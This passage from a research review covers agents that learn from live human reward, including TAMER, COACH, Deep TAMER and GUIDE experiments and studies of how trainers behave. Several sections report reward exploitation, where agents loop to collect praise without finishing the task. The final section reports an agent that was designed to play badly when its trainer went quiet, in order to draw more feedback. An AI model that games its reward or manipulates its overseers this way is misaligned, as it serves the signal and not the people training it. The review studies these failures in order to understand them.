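Knox and Stone therefore had 42 people train planning agents live, in the grid where the frog looks for water. Their algorithm, VI-TAMER, learns to predict human reward as TAMER does, but it also has a map of the grid and recalculates the value of every cell about 40 times per move. It comes close to maximising whatever reward it has learned, so if it fails at the task, the likely cause is the objective rather than slow learning.

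Success fell as the discount factor rose. Agents with a discount factor of 0 reached the water all five times significantly more often than agents with 0.9 (p = 0.03) or 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant, but each group had only seven to ten people. Of the 42 learned reward models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit. Even among trainers who punished more than they rewarded, half created one.

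The trainers' feedback also varied with the agent's discount factor. Everyone teaching an agent with a discount factor of 0 gave more positive reward than negative, while most people teaching agents with 0.99 or 1 gave more negative than positive. One trainer in the 0.9 group noticed that the agent responded little to the reward key and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

Punishing every action can work if reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode, because the agent then hurries there to stop the punishment. But if falling into a pit also ends the episode, the agent may do that instead.

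### Letting the task continue after the goal

The loop earns more reward than finishing because reaching the goal ends the reward. If reaching the end of the corridor instead puts the agent back at the start, where the trainer keeps giving +1 for each correct step, finishing is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while the loop is still worth 2.1. A generous trainer who adds the same bonus to every reward also does less harm in this version, because the agent collects the bonus whatever it does. In a task that ends, the bonus favours delaying the end.

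Knox and Stone call the version that ends *episodic* and the other *continuing*. They repeated the grid experiment with 107 people and a continuing task, and first reported the results in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013). Success no longer fell as the discount factor rose. Agents with a discount factor of 0.99 had the highest rate of full success, though the differences among discount factors below 1 were not significant.

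Planning ahead also had benefits that the success rate didn't measure. After training, Knox and Stone tested the agents that had learned to reach the water, starting them from each of ten cells off the usual route. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the water from all ten. The researchers then blocked the shortest route two cells below the water. Nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 agents at 0.9 and none at lower values.

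This suggests that some agents had learned where the trainer wanted them to go, not just which way to turn in each cell. One group may have visited the ten test cells more than another during training, which weakens the first comparison.

These agents could recalculate the whole grid because it had only 30 cells. In larger tasks, an agent has to concentrate on the states it can reach soon. Knox and Stone tested this with an agent that planned by trying out possible 40-step paths from its current cell, again with a discount factor of 0.99. In the continuing task, this agent took a median of 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for the agent that recalculated the whole grid.

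Positive reward probably caused this as well. Every value started at zero, and praise raised the values of cells near the agent, so unexplored cells had lower values than familiar ones. The agent kept returning to where it had received praise, so the trainer could never reward steps near the water. Starting with higher values would encourage exploration, but Knox and Stone warn that too much exploration would make the agent seem to ignore its trainer.

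Across the goal-only grid and a version with a pit, the results for a discount factor of 0.99 were roughly as follows:

| How the agent plans | Episodic task | Continuing task |
|---|---|---|
| Over the whole grid | Few trainers succeed | Almost all succeed |
| Outwards from its current cell | Some succeed | Some succeed |

In the episodic task with a pit, the weaker planner was significantly more likely than the stronger one to reach the water ten times (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was less likely to find the positive circuits. When an agent's objective is flawed, pursuing it less effectively can improve performance on the task.

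They recommend ignoring future human reward in current applications and treating long-range planning as a research problem. Their evidence supports planning only when the task continues past the goal and the agent can plan over nearly all of the task.

### Are people paying the agent or telling it something?

People may create these loops by accident, or they may never have meant their rewards as something for the agent to collect. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) suggest that a teacher might use reward as *reinforcement*, expecting the learner to repeat whatever earns it, or as *communication*, expecting the learner to understand it as a sign that the action was right.

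Both kinds of teacher would reward a rat for pressing a lever, so Ho and colleagues needed a task with several steps to tell them apart. Participants taught a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles. A path ran up the left side and along the top to a house, and the other four tiles were garden. The dog could collect praise on the path, turn down through the garden, receive two punishments, and return to the start of the path. A teacher who expected the dog to maximize its total reward would need to make the punishments in this loop outweigh the praise.

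In the first experiment, 39 people rated 24 separate moves, each by a different dog, on a scale from −1 (an electric shock) to +1 (treats). The six steps of the loop earned a total of +1.20 on average, and 36 people gave it a positive total. Of the 39, 35 said a dog would rather have two scoldings and four rounds of praise than nothing. Most people therefore rewarded the loop even though they expected a dog to enjoy this kind of exchange.

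*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed the same data and found two common teaching styles. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any move onto the path, even moves away from the house, so a dog could earn praise by pacing up and down. This second style doesn't fit either hypothesis neatly. Those people may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path first, or expecting it to recognise path and garden as different kinds of ground.

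Shocking a dog with a collar and telling it "bad dog" may call for different explanations. To check, Ho and colleagues gave 40 people a scale of physical consequences (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 a scale of scolding and praise. In the first group 36 people created loops, and in the second 35 did.

People might still remove the loops once a dog has learned. When 37 people taught one dog that was scripted to improve over several days, the garden loop earned +0.67 on the last day, and 24 people gave it a positive total. In a longer version with 41 people, the loop earned only +0.19 after the dog had behaved perfectly for seven days, a total not distinguishable from zero. This is the study's best evidence against a simple communication account, because people did cut their rewards. But they still praised each correct step, and other loops may still have earned positive reward.

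### When the learner exploits the reward

The dogs in those experiments ignored the teacher's feedback. Ho and colleagues next ran three experiments, each with 180 people, in which the learner did learn from feedback. Some learners maximised the sum of rewards. Others treated each reward as evidence about which policy the teacher wanted, much as SABL does. Each teacher had ten short "days" to train the learner and five feedback buttons, ranging from a shock to a biscuit.

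People taught all the learners to stay mostly on the path. They could generally teach the evidence-based learners to enter the house as well, but often failed with the reward maximisers, which kept collecting praise on the path. Simulated teachers succeeded with every type of learner, including the reward maximisers, by rewarding only arrival at the house and punishing walking backwards or entering the garden.

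The human teachers did not cut rewards for steps along the path in response to this exploitation. In the first of the three experiments, they gave slightly more reward to the learners that planned with a map, which were especially good at exploiting those rewards. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

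This seems to conflict with Knox and Stone's finding that people gave relatively more punishment to agents with high discount factors. But Ho and colleagues measured the reward for particular correct steps, while Knox and Stone measured the overall balance of reward and punishment. An agent that loops makes more wrong moves, so it can receive more punishment even if the teacher judges each move as before.

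Ho and colleagues' task ended at the house, and planning on human reward is most likely to fail in tasks that end. In a continuing version, the agent would probably stop preferring the garden loop, because the loop's total of +0.67 over six steps is only about 0.11 per step, and teachers gave several times that for correct steps on the path. The agent could still pace up and down the path if teachers praised every path tile.

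The study gives strong evidence that people don't naturally design rewards for a learner that adds them up. It gives less evidence about how real children and dogs interpret rewards, since every learner was a program. The later experiments in *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* are consistent with the finding about people. Participants expected a harmless punishment that conveyed a message to work as well as a harmful one.

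### Planning on task reward, with human advice

If a program can compute a task reward, the agent can plan ahead on that reward and use the human signal in another way. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) tried eight ways of doing this in Mountain Car. They trained TAMER first, then passed its model of human reward, Ĥ, to a Sarsa agent that lost one point per time step. They used one model from a typical trainer and one from the best of 19 trainers.

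The table describes the results over 500 episodes when the agent's initial value estimates were low:

| Technique | What it does with Ĥ | Effect on total task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Adds it to Q only when choosing an action | Best |
| Control sharing | Sometimes lets TAMER choose the action | Second best |
| Reward shaping | Adds it to the task reward | Clear gain |
| Permanent bonus | Adds it to Q for both choosing and learning | Clear gain |
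| Starting values | Trains Q to match it before learning begins | Small gain |
| State bonus | Rewards moves to states where its highest prediction is higher | Little effect |
| Extra action | Adds "do what TAMER would do" to the possible actions | Gain with the best trainer's model, loss with the typical one |
| Extra feature | Gives it to the value model as another input | Loss |

In action biasing, the agent adds Ĥ's weighted predictions to its own value estimates only when choosing an action. Suppose the car estimates −100 for accelerating left and −98 for accelerating right, so it would normally go right. If Ĥ predicts 0.8 for left and −0.2 for right, and the weight is 10, the scores become −100 + 8 = −92 and −98 − 2 = −100, so the car goes left. It then updates its estimate for left using only the task reward of −1.

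Reward shaping would add the same 8 points to the task reward, so the car would record +7 for going left. The update would pass part of that reward back to earlier actions, and a loop of such moves could become a positive circuit. With action biasing, a mistaken Ĥ can make the car waste time, but it still records what happened accurately.

This is probably why influencing the choice works better than altering the value estimate, though Knox and Stone explained it differently in 2010. They noticed that most of the successful techniques pushed the agent gently towards TAMER's choice and then faded. In action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping, the influence of Ĥ shrank by 2 per cent per episode, so it halved about every 34 episodes. They also suspected that settings tuned for the original value model worked less well with techniques that changed that model at the start.

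The initial estimates mattered too. If every action's estimate starts at 0 in a task with negative rewards, trying an action lowers its estimate. Pushing the car towards TAMER's choice then makes that choice look worse than the untried alternatives. With estimates starting near −120, a good action looks better after the car tries it.

A follow-up, *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2011), found more clearly that changing the agent's choice of action worked better than changing its updates, and that action biasing and control sharing did especially well. The Advise experiments only partly support this, since action biasing beat reward shaping but control sharing did not. So it seems safer to add human advice to the agent's own estimates than to let the advice replace them on some steps.

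In the 2010 experiments, the trainer had to finish before the agent began learning from task reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) removed this restriction. Its algorithm learns from human and task reward at the same time and adjusts the influence of Ĥ for different times and situations, so a trainer can step in whenever the agent needs help.

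### Which reading each result favours

The episodic experiments are evidence against treating human reward as a quantity to maximise. They fit the other readings in which the agent never adds up future rewards, including TAMER's, which treats rewards as labels, and Advise's, which treats them as votes. Ho and colleagues' results don't distinguish between labels and votes either, because a TAMER agent would have ignored the future praise that trapped the reward maximisers. Only the continuing-task results favour maximising, because they show that an agent can sometimes learn a goal from rewards that people didn't design for that purpose.

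The evidence for COACH's reading of human reward as an advantage is mixed. This reading predicts that trainers will reward a dog less as it learns, but it doesn't predict positive circuits. Suppose every move costs 1 point of task reward and the agent doesn't discount. The advantage of a move is then −1, plus the value of the new state, minus the value of the old one. Around a loop the state values cancel, so the advantages of a six-move loop add up to −6. A trainer who gave exact advantages under a fixed policy would never give such a loop a positive total, but most of Ho and colleagues' participants did.

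The results of the techniques for combining rewards support treating a press as a judgement about which action to take. The failure of the state bonus also supports this, because it suggests that Ĥ ranked the actions within a state well but carried little information about which states were better. Knox and Stone caution that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which did not use that information.

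## Does live reward work from pixels? Deep TAMER, Deep COACH and GUIDE

In most of the experiments described so far, a program gave the agent a few useful facts about its situation, such as the features of a Tetris board or the ball in the TurtleBot's camera image. For many tasks nobody knows how to write such a program, so the agent has to learn from the image itself.

Learning from images is hard because each image contains many numbers and a trainer gives few signals. Warnell and colleagues extended TAMER to images as Deep TAMER and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The agent's state was the two most recent screens, each 160 by 160 grey pixels, or 51,200 numbers in total. The neural network that predicted human reward from them had about 78,000 adjustable parameters, but a trainer gave only about 1,000 signals in a 15-minute session. With so few examples, a large network can fit every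 signal it has seen and still predict badly on new screens. Deep reinforcement learning usually overcomes this with tens of millions of frames of play, far more than a person could watch.

### Learning to compress the screen first

Warnell and colleagues trained most of the network before the human trainer started, using an *autoencoder*. This consists of an encoder, which compresses the two screens into 100 numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the screens from those numbers. Training adjusts both networks to make the rebuilt pixels as close as possible to the originals. This step required no human judgement, only screens, which came from an agent playing at random. The researchers then dropped the decoder and kept the encoder's 76,035 parameters fixed.

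That left the trainer with a small "head" to teach, made up of two layers of 16 units followed by one output for each of the game's four actions. A thousand presses is still not many for the head's roughly 2,000 parameters, but the ratio is much more manageable.

The program also used each press more than once. It stored every signal in a *feedback replay buffer*, together with the frames in that signal's credit window, and updated the head on two occasions:

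- As soon as the trainer pressed a key, it trained on that signal, so that the press had an immediate effect.
- Every ten steps, it trained on a random sample of stored signals.

Trainers pressed a key about once every 25 steps, so 100 steps produced about four updates from new presses and ten from the buffer. At 20 steps per second, a 15-minute session allows about 1,800 updates from the buffer.

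Deep TAMER's buffer makes it slow to adapt when a trainer's standards change. The original TAMER adapts because recent presses gradually outweigh old ones. Deep TAMER keeps every signal and samples from them at random, so late in the session it is as likely to train on a press from the first minute as on one from the last. A trainer who has become stricter must give enough new signals to outnumber the old ones.

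### Fifteen minutes of Bowling

In Bowling, the player moves a figure up or down, releases the ball, and can make it curve once on its way to the pins. The highest possible score is 270. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) explains why the game is difficult for an agent that learns from the score. When the agent knocks down all the pins in one turn, it receives the points only after the next turn, combined with that turn's points. A trainer can see the pins fall and reward the roll at once.

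Nine people took part in the Deep TAMER experiment. Each played two games, practised training an agent for ten minutes while an experimenter answered questions, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents passed the trainers' own average score after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's average score after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms learned nothing useful in the same amount of time.

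This is good evidence that people can train an agent from pixels, and that trainers don't have to play as well as the agents they train. But the trainers' scores came from only two games each, before they had much practice. The professional's score is a better standard, and the agents reached it only at the end of the session.

Five people also trained agents with the original, linear TAMER on the same screens, and these agents failed to learn. Warnell and colleagues think a linear model is too simple for pixels. They are probably right, but Deep TAMER also had the pre-trained encoder and the replay buffer, so the comparison doesn't show which of the changes mattered.

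Xiao and colleagues' system, FRESH, matched Deep TAMER in Bowling without live training. A person watches recordings of the agent, slowed down if necessary, and marks actions and states as good or bad. A neural network learns to predict these labels, and the program adds a bonus to the game's own reward when the prediction is favourable and confident. The network makes ten separate predictions, each learned from a different sample of the labels, and confidence is measured by how closely they agree. With a single prediction, the agents scored below a human expert. With ten, they averaged 187, which is 21 per cent above the expert and close to the average of around 180 that Xiao and colleagues give for Deep TAMER.

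FRESH avoids the problem of reaction time but, unlike Deep TAMER, needs a task reward. It also ran into a form of positive circuit, in which the agent could get stuck collecting the bonus early in training, so the researchers added a penalty whenever the screen hardly changed. Labels on actions alone worked almost as well as labels on both actions and states, but labels on states alone were not enough. TAMER had also failed when it tried to predict human reward from the state alone.

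### What agents score without a trainer

When Warnell and colleagues ran their experiment, the autonomous agents they cited had scored between 35 and 70 in Bowling after days of training. The best agents now score far higher. Clark, Evers and Hare (2025), in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, list scores for several agents after 200 million frames. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives results after only 10 million, and *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) covers two agents that use very different amounts of data. For comparison, an average human player scores 161.

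| Agent | Frames of play | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | None needed | 23 |
| DQN | 200 million | 30 |
| Rainbow | 200 million | 43 |
| Agent57 | 1 billion | 34 |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 240 |
| DreamerV3 | 10 million | 101 |
| DreamerV3 | 200 million | 250 |
| MEME | 200 million | 262 |

Deep TAMER's lead in final score had ended by 2020, when *Agent57* reported 251 for its own agent and 260 for MuZero. Deep TAMER's lead in speed has lasted much better. DreamerV3 still scored well below the average human after ten million frames, which is about 46 hours of play at the console's normal speed. Deep TAMER's trainers needed 15 minutes, plus the random play that supplied screens for the encoder.

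As with Tetris, the trainers knew what a good roll looked like, while the autonomous agents had to learn this. But people are no longer the only source of such knowledge. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) used an AI coding agent to write and revise ordinary programs that played 57 Atari games, with no human trainer and no neural network in the finished player. After about a million steps of play, the median score was far above that of standard deep reinforcement learning with the same amount of experience, though results varied a lot between games. The coding agent could check its work against the game's score. This makes live human reward harder to justify as a shortcut in video games that already have a score, but doesn't affect tasks where only a person can judge the result.

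### Deep COACH in Minecraft

Arumugam and colleagues adapted COACH to images in a similar way. Their agent walked around a room in Minecraft and received colour images of 84 by 84 pixels. They trained an autoencoder on 10,000 images from random walking, froze the encoder, and put a small policy network on top of it. They used the same encoder for both of their tasks, and because it was frozen, feedback on a new task couldn't damage what it had already learned.

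Deep COACH also has a replay buffer, but it stores *windows* of experience, each ending with a key press. If the trainer stays silent for six steps and presses a key on the seventh, those seven steps form one window. A window keeps at most the latest ten steps. At every step, the program picks 16 windows at random, calculates an eligibility trace for each, multiplies each trace by the feedback from its window's final press, and updates the policy with the average.

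The actions in these windows came from older versions of the policy. To correct for this, the program multiplies each action's contribution by an *importance ratio*, the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the agent took it. If an action's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, it counts half as much.

The ratio doesn't correct for a change in what the trainer means. If trainers judge an action relative to the agent's current behaviour, as COACH assumes, their feedback can go out of date when that behaviour changes, like early praise for the virtual dog's detour. Deep COACH would keep replaying that praise from its buffer, which conflicts with COACH's assumption about human reward.

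Arumugam and colleagues also worried that trainers would give up if their presses had no visible effect. A policy can give one action such a high probability that it takes hundreds of punishments to change the policy's behaviour. They prevented this with *entropy regularisation*, an extra term in the update that pushes the actions' probabilities towards equality, where entropy is highest. They gave the term a large weight of 1.5.

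Suppose an agent has three actions and always takes the most probable one. It uses COACH's update on softmax preferences, with a learning rate of 0.1, and the trainer punishes its present choice:

| Probabilities of the three actions | Punishments before the agent changes its choice |
|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | About 350 |
| 0.36, 0.32, 0.32 | 2 |

In the first row, the favoured action has a large lead, and each press reduces that lead only slightly. Arumugam and colleagues saw this happen with the original COACH, which sometimes became "locked" into repeating one action whatever the trainer did.

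An agent that sampled its actions from a policy like the one in the second row would wander, and the trainer couldn't tell what it had learned. Deep COACH therefore always takes the most probable action. This makes the agent's behavior look consistent, but a few presses from the trainer can still change which action it takes.

This departs from COACH's convergence argument, which assumes that the agent picks actions at random according to their probabilities. The importance ratio relies on the same assumption, so it divides by 0.36 for an action that the agent was certain to take. Arumugam and colleagues accept the mismatch because they think behaviour that trainers can't interpret would be worse. That seems reasonable for a practical system, but it means the original proof doesn't apply to Deep COACH.

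### Two tasks and two trainers

The agent could go forward, turn left or turn right. In the first task, it had to walk to a gold block in the middle of the room. In the second, it had to keep walking clockwise around the edge. The second task shows why someone might want a human trainer, since a simple task reward for reaching each corner would teach the agent to stand in one corner and collect reward.

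| Algorithm | Walk to the gold block (5 trials) | Walk around the edge (3 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep COACH | Reached it consistently after a few episodes | Learned to circle the room |
| Deep TAMER | Reached it consistently after a few episodes | Circled slowly, with frequent stops |
| Original COACH, using the same encoder | Sometimes reached it, but failed to generalise | No regular pattern |

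With Deep COACH, each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 presses, which is impressively few for learning from images. But Minecraft was running at a fifth of its normal speed, and both trainers were co-authors of the paper who knew how the algorithm worked and did a warm-up run before each trial. Arumugam and colleagues say they wanted to show what was possible, not that most users would succeed.

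The comparison with Deep TAMER is also flawed, because Deep COACH trained on its buffer at every step, while Deep TAMER did so only every ten steps, the interval that Warnell and colleagues had used for Bowling. Ten steps lasted half a second in Bowling but at least 2.5 seconds in Minecraft. In a 500-step run of the second task, Deep TAMER therefore got about 50 updates from its buffer, compared with nearly 500 for Deep COACH. This could explain why, as Arumugam and colleagues noticed, Deep TAMER needed many presses before its behaviour changed at all.

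Both agents sometimes forgot what they had learned. Late in the second task, the Deep COACH agent occasionally cut across the middle of the room, but it almost always recovered after a few more updates. In some Deep TAMER trials, the agent never recovered. Arumugam and colleagues attribute Deep COACH's lapses to unlucky samples from the buffer. Entropy regularisation may also have contributed, because if two presses can change the agent's choice, so can a couple of misleading updates.

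### GUIDE: a score at every moment

*GUIDE* avoids the shortage of signals because the trainer's hovering mouse supplies a score between −1 and +1 at every step. The program adds this score to the task reward and gives the total to DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. Meanwhile, a separate network learns to predict the trainer's scores. When the trainer leaves, the agent continues to learn from the network's predictions.

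In Bahrpeyma's classification, TAMER and Deep TAMER replace the task reward with predicted human reward, while COACH and Advise use feedback to adjust the policy. GUIDE returns to the method used with Sophie, in which the agent maximises human reward alongside a task reward. It uses a discount factor of 0.99. At that value, the planning agents in Knox and Stone's episodic grid usually got caught in positive circuits.

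The rules of GUIDE's three tasks protect it from this trap:

- In Bowling, a simplified version of the Atari game, the agent makes one decision per roll and gets its points straight away. A game always has ten rolls, so the agent can't prolong it.
- In Find Treasure, it searches a maze that it can only partly see. It gets 10 points for the treasure and loses 1 for every step, and an episode lasts at most 15 seconds.
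- In Hide-and-Seek, it chases a scripted opponent through a maze under the same rules.

The trainer can add at most 1 point per step and each step subtracts 1 point, so no loop in the mazes can earn more than zero. GUIDE's success therefore doesn't show that maximising human reward is safe in a task without a per-step penalty.

Fifty people who knew nothing about the algorithms or the tasks trained agents with GUIDE, many more than in the Deep TAMER and Deep COACH experiments. They gave feedback for ten minutes per game, and a model trained to imitate their feedback then replaced them for another ten. (*Pref-GUIDE*, which uses the same data, reports five minutes of feedback for Bowling.) In Bowling, GUIDE did only slightly better than DDPG with no trainer. In the maze games, its success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher than DDPG's, and it reached DDPG's level in half the time.

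Part of the benefit probably came from better exploration. In Find Treasure, after two minutes of feedback, agents taught by the 15 people who scored best on a set of cognitive tests uncovered the maze faster than agents without a trainer. By the end of training, the two groups of agents explored at about the same rate.

These results are the best evidence so far that ordinary people can help an agent learn from images. The GUIDE agents also did well against a version of Deep TAMER adapted to continuous actions, with a success rate up to 50 percentage points higher in the mazes. That comparison is much less informative because the Deep TAMER agents had no task reward, ignored future reward, and received discrete button feedback instead of a continuous score. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Testing whether hovering a mouse is better than pressing buttons would have required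 running GUIDE with both.

They also trained agents on a reward that experts had written for the two maze games. It gave points for exploring until the target came into view, then for getting closer to it. They treated these agents' performance as an upper limit for GUIDE. A live trainer has little to add when a designer can write such a reward.

There is less evidence for the learned stand-in. The researchers showed examples of plausible predictions on new episodes, but these don't show how much the predictions improved the agents. *Pref-GUIDE* found that trainers gave very different scores to almost identical moments at different times in a session, and a network trained to predict the scores can't reproduce that inconsistency. When the researchers replaced the stand-in with one that combined the judgements of all 50 trainers, agents in all three games learned more after the trainer had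 left.

### How much does the frozen encoder contribute?

Deep TAMER and Deep COACH both depend on a frozen encoder, and neither was tested without one. If most of the benefit comes from the encoder, these results show only that live reward can train a small network on 100 well-chosen numbers, which is similar to what TAMER did with Tetris.

In Minecraft, the original COACH performed badly even with the same encoder as Deep COACH, so a good encoder isn't enough. FRESH suggests that pre-training may not always be necessary either. Its feedback network processed the screen with its own layers, and Xiao and colleagues began training it on only 500 labels from random play. But FRESH also had the game's reward to correct its mistakes.

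Frozen encoders can help autonomous agents even when they were trained on unrelated images. Clark and colleagues gave agents a memory of earlier screens and used frozen encoders to compress them. Encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs worked better than shrinking the screen, and larger encoders were no better than small ones. However, the agents processed the current screen with a second encoder that kept learning, so the result doesn't show that a frozen encoder is enough by itself.

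Pretraining the encoder this way may work less well in more complicated tasks, for two reasons. First, an autoencoder is trained to reproduce the whole image, so it may use most of its 100 numbers for the background and lose a small object that matters, such as a distant ball. Second, random play has to reach the situations that the trainer will want to judge. A random player in Bowling soon sees balls, pins and most of the lane, and one in a single Minecraft room sees all four walls. In a building with many rooms, it might never leave the first, so the encoder would not be trained on images of the others.

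Researchers could first investigate this on recorded sessions, without live trainers. Deep TAMER's head learns to predict presses, so they could train several heads on the same recorded presses, each with a different encoder, and compare their predictions on held-out presses. One encoder could be pre-trained on random play, one on photographs, and one left with random parameters. If the untrained encoder did almost as well, the pre-training would matter less than the small head and the replay buffer. Researchers would then need to test the most promising encoders with live trainers, because better predictions don't guarantee better behaviour.

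## How much do trainers differ, and how long do they keep going?

Two people can train the same algorithm on the same task and end up with very different agents. One may be more skilled, judging the agent's actions more accurately or promptly. They may also use the buttons differently, as the reward-focused and punishment-focused dog trainers did, or want different behaviour from the agent. Either may give less feedback as the session goes on. Any of these can lead to a poor agent, and each needs a different remedy.

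### Which people train better agents?

The researchers behind *GUIDE* tested the abilities of their 50 participants before training began. The participants did six short tests, with six trials of each:

- line up a ball with a target by eye
- click as soon as the screen changes colour
- predict where a moving ball will be one second later
- find the shape that can't be rotated to match another
- find the shape that fits together with another
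- watch an agent move through a maze, seeing only part of it at a time, then pick out that maze from three

People who ranked higher on these tests trained better agents. The two tests with shapes predicted overall success best. The strength of the relationship is unclear because the paper gives a correlation coefficient of 7.522, and a coefficient can't be larger than 1. Moving the decimal point would make it 0.752, but a coefficient that high with 50 people would give a p-value far below the reported 0.001. If the p-value is right and covers all 50 people, the coefficient was about 0.45, and the ranking accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the agents' performance.

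Participants took the tests before training, so a lucky training session can't have improved their scores. But people who made more effort on the tests may also have made more effort as trainers. The tests mostly measure spatial ability, and the bowling game and two mazes are mostly spatial tasks too. Someone good at rotating shapes might not be good at teaching Cobot which remarks people enjoy.

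*How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) found an even sharper divide between trainers when 79 undergraduates at the University of Texas trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. Late in training, 23 of the agents cleared at most one line per game, 47 cleared more than 100, and only two cleared between 5 and 20.

The students' skill probably differed less than these scores suggest. Every cleared line in Tetris makes room for more pieces, so a slightly better policy can earn a far higher score. For 60 of the students, the agent also sometimes made bad moves on purpose, as part of an experiment described below. And because the study compared one agent per student, we can't tell poor trainers from unlucky ones. To measure skill, researchers would need to have each person train several agents and check whether the same people did well every time.

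In the largest study, *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (2015), Li, Hung and Whiteson recruited 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 (209 adults and 352 children) at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam. Each visitor trained a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario Bros, and agents learned from both adults and children. The researchers say that the effects of changing the training interface differed by age and gender, but give no figures. They don't say whether adults trained better agents than children did.

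There is no sign that programming experience helps, though few studies have checked. The Mountain Car trainers without a computer science background did as well as the rest, but there were only four of them. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) reports an online Tetris study that recruited at least eight people with no programming skills, but doesn't compare them with the other participants.

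### Different habits and different goals

In the online study, 38 of the trainers also completed a questionnaire on empathy and competitiveness. Competitiveness had no significant relationship with how much feedback they gave or how well their agents played.

Among trainers who saw a graph of the agent's scores, the more empathetic ones gave more feedback (r = 0.60), but their agents played no better. Among trainers who saw a graph of the agent's uncertainty, the more empathetic ones had agents that played worse (r = −0.73). These trainers may have pressed buttons to help an agent that seemed unsure, even when they had no opinion about its move. But each group had only about a dozen people, and the researchers calculated 24 correlations, so at least one would probably look significant by chance.

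Some trainers get low scores because they want something the game doesn't reward. In the museum, many people first taught Mario to run to the right, which is how he finishes a level and earns 100 points. Later they tried to teach him tricks that earn nothing, such as picking up a mushroom. To do this they had to stop him from always running right, so the scores fell even if he was learning what they wanted.

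### Are trainers tired or satisfied?

Feedback usually declines during training. In the museum study, it rose at first and then fell steeply, even though no session lasted more than 15 minutes. In the online Tetris study, people could train as often as they liked for a week, but everyone with the ordinary interface had stopped training by the time their agent had placed 2,800 pieces.

As with Cobot's users, this could mean boredom or satisfaction, and it could also mean fatigue. The difference matters because a tired trainer stops correcting mistakes, while a satisfied trainer stays silent because there is little left to correct. A count of button presses looks the same in both cases, but other measurements could distinguish them:

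| Test | If the trainer is tired | If the trainer is satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| A scripted agent never improves | Feedback falls anyway | Feedback stays steady |
| A good agent suddenly makes obvious mistakes | The trainer misses many of them | The trainer punishes them |
| The trainer takes a break | Feedback recovers | Feedback stays low |
| The program times responses to clear mistakes | They get slower | They stay about the same |

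Boredom would complicate these tests, since a bored trainer might be alert enough to notice a mistake but not care, and a short break might not help.

The GUIDE experiments and the two Tetris studies report no direct measure of workload or fatigue. Li and colleagues used a questionnaire to ask people how they felt about the training, but the published results cover only empathy and competitiveness. Metz and colleagues criticise research on human feedback for often disregarding human factors, and list exhaustion among the things a model of the trainer might include.

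Knox and colleagues thought that people who knew they were teaching might stop giving feedback once the agent played well enough to satisfy them, and that researchers might have to deceive trainers to get more. So the team told 27 students that the agent was learning from their feedback, and another 30 that they were critiquing a recording. Both groups were in fact training a live agent.

Over 720 moves, the two groups gave similar amounts of feedback and trained similarly good agents. In a Bayesian analysis, "no difference" was more than four times as probable as the alternative tested. This is a good reason not to deceive trainers. It doesn't rule out that trainers give less feedback because they are satisfied with the agent's play, since critics may also have less to say about a recording once the play is good.

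The students in this experiment responded very often, perhaps because the instructions told them to press a key whenever the agent made a good or bad move. In their next experiment, Knox and colleagues asked a different group of students to press a key only if they felt it was necessary to reward or punish the agent, and these students gave feedback less often. The comparison is rough because the groups were different, but it suggests that the wording of the instructions can affect how much feedback people give.

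### An agent that misbehaves for attention

The second experiment tested whether an agent could get more feedback by playing badly when its trainer went quiet. At each move, the program ranked the possible placements by predicted human reward, then chose the best, the second best, the one a quarter of the way down the ranking, the middle one or the worst. It was generally more likely to choose a bad placement when the trainer had given less feedback recently.

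The program gave each move one fifth of the weight of the move after it. A trainer who had responded to every move had a feedback frequency of 1. If they skipped one move, the frequency fell to 0.2, and if they skipped the next one too, it fell to 0.04. A satisfied trainer who did not respond to one good placement could therefore see the agent's play get worse almost immediately.

Nineteen students trained an ordinary TAMER agent, and 30 trained the misbehaving one. Another 30 trained an agent whose misbehavior depended on a different student's feedback, so that it played badly about as often but not in response to its own trainer.

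Misbehaviour didn't significantly increase feedback, and it led to worse agents. In testing, Knox and colleagues had the agents always make the move they rated best, so deliberate mistakes didn't lower the scores. The ordinary agents still did significantly better than both misbehaving groups (p = 0.015 and p = 0.024).

The researchers then looked only at trainers whose agents had learned to clear more than ten lines. Among these, students whose agent responded to their silence gave somewhat more feedback than those with an ordinary agent, but the difference was only marginal (p < 0.1). Knox and colleagues take this as evidence that misbehaviour can attract attention. However, this analysis kept 16 trainers of ordinary agents and only ten from each misbehaving group. Training an agent that keeps making deliberate mistakes probably takes unusual attentiveness, so the trainers who remained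 in those groups might have given more feedback anyway.

Knox and colleagues offer two explanations for the worse learning. The extra feedback may have been about mediocre and bad moves, which doesn't help an agent choose between the best ones. Or the trainers may have become frustrated and judged less carefully. To test which is right, Knox and colleagues suggest relabelling all the recorded moves with a single fixed scoring rule. If the ordinary agents still learned more, the cause would be the moves rather than the trainers' judgement.

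### Showing trainers a graph

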